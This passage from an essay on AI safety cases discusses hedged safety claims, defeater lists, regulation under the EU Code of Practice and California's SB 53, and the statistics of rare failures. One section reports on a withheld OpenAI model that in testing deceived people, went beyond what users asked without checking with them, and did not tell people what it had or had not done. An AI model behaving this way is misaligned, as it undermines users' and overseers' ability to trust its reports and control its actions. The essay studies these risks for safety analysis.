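This handles exceptions better than a hedge does. Pietroski and Rey's promise has to be kept only after an exception has turned up, but the writer of a safety case should look for exceptions before anyone uses the system. The table also shows the indefinite part of the proviso as a doubt that the developer hasn't eliminated, instead of hiding it behind "other things being equal".

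The method doesn't produce a probability. A developer who has eliminated seven of eight doubts isn't 87.5% sure of the claim, because the eighth may matter more than the other seven. The score also depends on who wrote the list, and a developer could raise it by adding doubts that are easy to eliminate. Having a reviewer add hard doubts is therefore more useful than having a long list.

### Criticisms and replies

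Many engineers who write safety cases professionally dislike the ones AI researchers have drafted. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object mainly that the AI safety cases start too late in development. In aviation, they write, the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on decisions engineers made throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are only one part of that argument. AI researchers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. This is close to arguing from a clean test, which has the limits Butler and Finelli described.

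They also found an AI safety case that claims a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and gives evidence, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. That argument should explain why what happened in the tests will also happen in use. Without it, the safety case leaves the premise about conditions unstated.

Other critics reject safety cases for AI in general. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Dillon Bowen and others complain that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development, and that its owners revise it until they retire the system. They say Bowen's group has misread the British military standard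 it cites, since the Ministry of Defence has extensive guidance on managing equipment throughout its life.

The reply describes good practice fairly, but it doesn't resolve Greenblatt's worry. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only justify a decision already made, so they know that the format doesn't prevent this. A developer that wants to release M will find it easier to argue for release than to look for doubts that would stop it. Requiring evidence from throughout M's development gives outsiders more to check only if they can see that evidence.

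Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft designers work to a specification and know what each part is for, while AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it, so methods from aviation may not transfer easily. An unannounced update can also leave a hospital with a safety case for a model it no longer uses. Feakins and colleagues want developers to change training in response to identified hazards, for example to limit knowledge useful for weapons. These positions are compatible, because a developer can choose its training data carefully and still be surprised by the result. If that happens, the safety case has to change with the model.

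### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a list of defeaters. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of those conditions occurs. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed to reconsidering its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

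This requirement is much better than "other things being equal". M's developer would have to list ciphers as well as long conversations, because anyone can foresee that people will try ciphers, even if nobody has tested them on M. But the requirement doesn't cover conditions that nobody foresees, and the Code lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could therefore state clearly when its justification would fail and still have set lenient criteria.

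California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose M's developer says that M refuses requests for help with weapons, but knows that M answers 29% of such requests when they are mildly worded. Adding "other things being equal" might make the claim true on some philosophers' accounts, but it would be a poor defence in California, where a true statement can still break the law if it is misleading.

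The law has two important limits. First, it exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that never tested mild wording might escape liability if a court thought the omission reasonable. Second, "catastrophic" covers only a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert help with biological or chemical weapons, a model evading its developer's control, and some autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes such conduct similarly in its definition of loss of control. A misleading claim about how M answers suicidal patients would normally fall outside this part of the law.

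### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't tell people about things it had or hadn't done.

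The tests could support this decision much more easily than they could have supported a release. A developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a failure is rarer than one in 10,000, but a few failures in a much smaller set of tests can show that it is more common. For example, five failures in 1,000 independent tests imply with 95% confidence a true rate of at least about 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000. OpenAI could also compare GPT-6.1 with a model already on sale. If GPT-6.1 deceived people more often than that model under the same conditions, OpenAI didn't need to know how often it would do so in use.

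A claim with exceptions can thus justify withholding a model even when the claim is too weak to justify deployment. But the public still doesn't know what level of failure ruled out deployment. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle, which suggests that OpenAI weighed failures against usefulness and had no single cutoff for deception.

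Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. If OpenAI had decided that the same results were tolerable, its customers might have learned of them only from the system card, if at all. Shelving the model also doesn't remove every risk. Jain said the company wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, and staff can be harmed by a model that is never released, or cause harm with it.

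### When one failure could be a catastrophe

The best argument for relying on hedged claims even when the stakes are extreme is that there are no other claims to rely on. Airlines fly aircraft although nobody has tested the software for 340,000 years, and doctors prescribe drugs whose rarest side effects no trial was large enough to find. A society that allowed only technology whose safety claims had no exceptions would have to do without technology. Withholding a model can also lead to deaths, for instance if it would have found a flaw in a hospital's software before an attacker did. And where other models already give the same dangerous help, M's failures add less to the risk, although every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others.

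Defenders can also point to gradual release, in which the developer lets a few customers use M, watches for failures and then lets in more. This is a good way to find failures but not to avoid the first one, which the developer may be unable to undo. On Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, each time the total number of dangerous requests doubles, an assessor whose only evidence is a clean record should expect a first failure with a probability of about one half.

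The comparison with aircraft also has two weaknesses. Each crash was terrible but had a limited number of victims, and engineers could investigate it and change the design of later aircraft. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people, so nobody plans to wait for one and learn from it. Aircraft software also doesn't usually face people who are paid to find an input that makes it fail.

Another objection concerns the argument for safety itself, which may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set this out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the risk from particle physics experiments. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe,

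P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million according to M's safety case. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious error, such as relying on a filter that shares M's blind spots, and that the chance of a catastrophe would then be one in 1,000. The total chance is therefore about one in 100,000, a hundred times the safety case's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. More tests of the same kind would hardly change this total, but an independent reviewer who looked for the error might change it.

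So for extreme harms the objections seem stronger, at least against decisions that rely only on M's refusals. The developer should also limit the damage when M does answer, for example by leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of training, or by restricting the riskiest capabilities to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Refusals can then be one layer among several, so the hedged claim doesn't have to be backed by tests showing that they almost never fail. But somebody still has to judge how likely the layers are to fail together, and nobody has a good way of measuring that for failures this rare.

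For the hospital's appointments desk, the decision is fairly easy. Suppose it receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year, and the retrained M has passed 10,000 tests that resembled what patients write. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 failures a year, and staff can call back a patient who got a bad answer. If the developer offered the same M, with detailed knowledge of pathogens, to the public, the same 10,000 clean tests would be too few by a factor of thousands.
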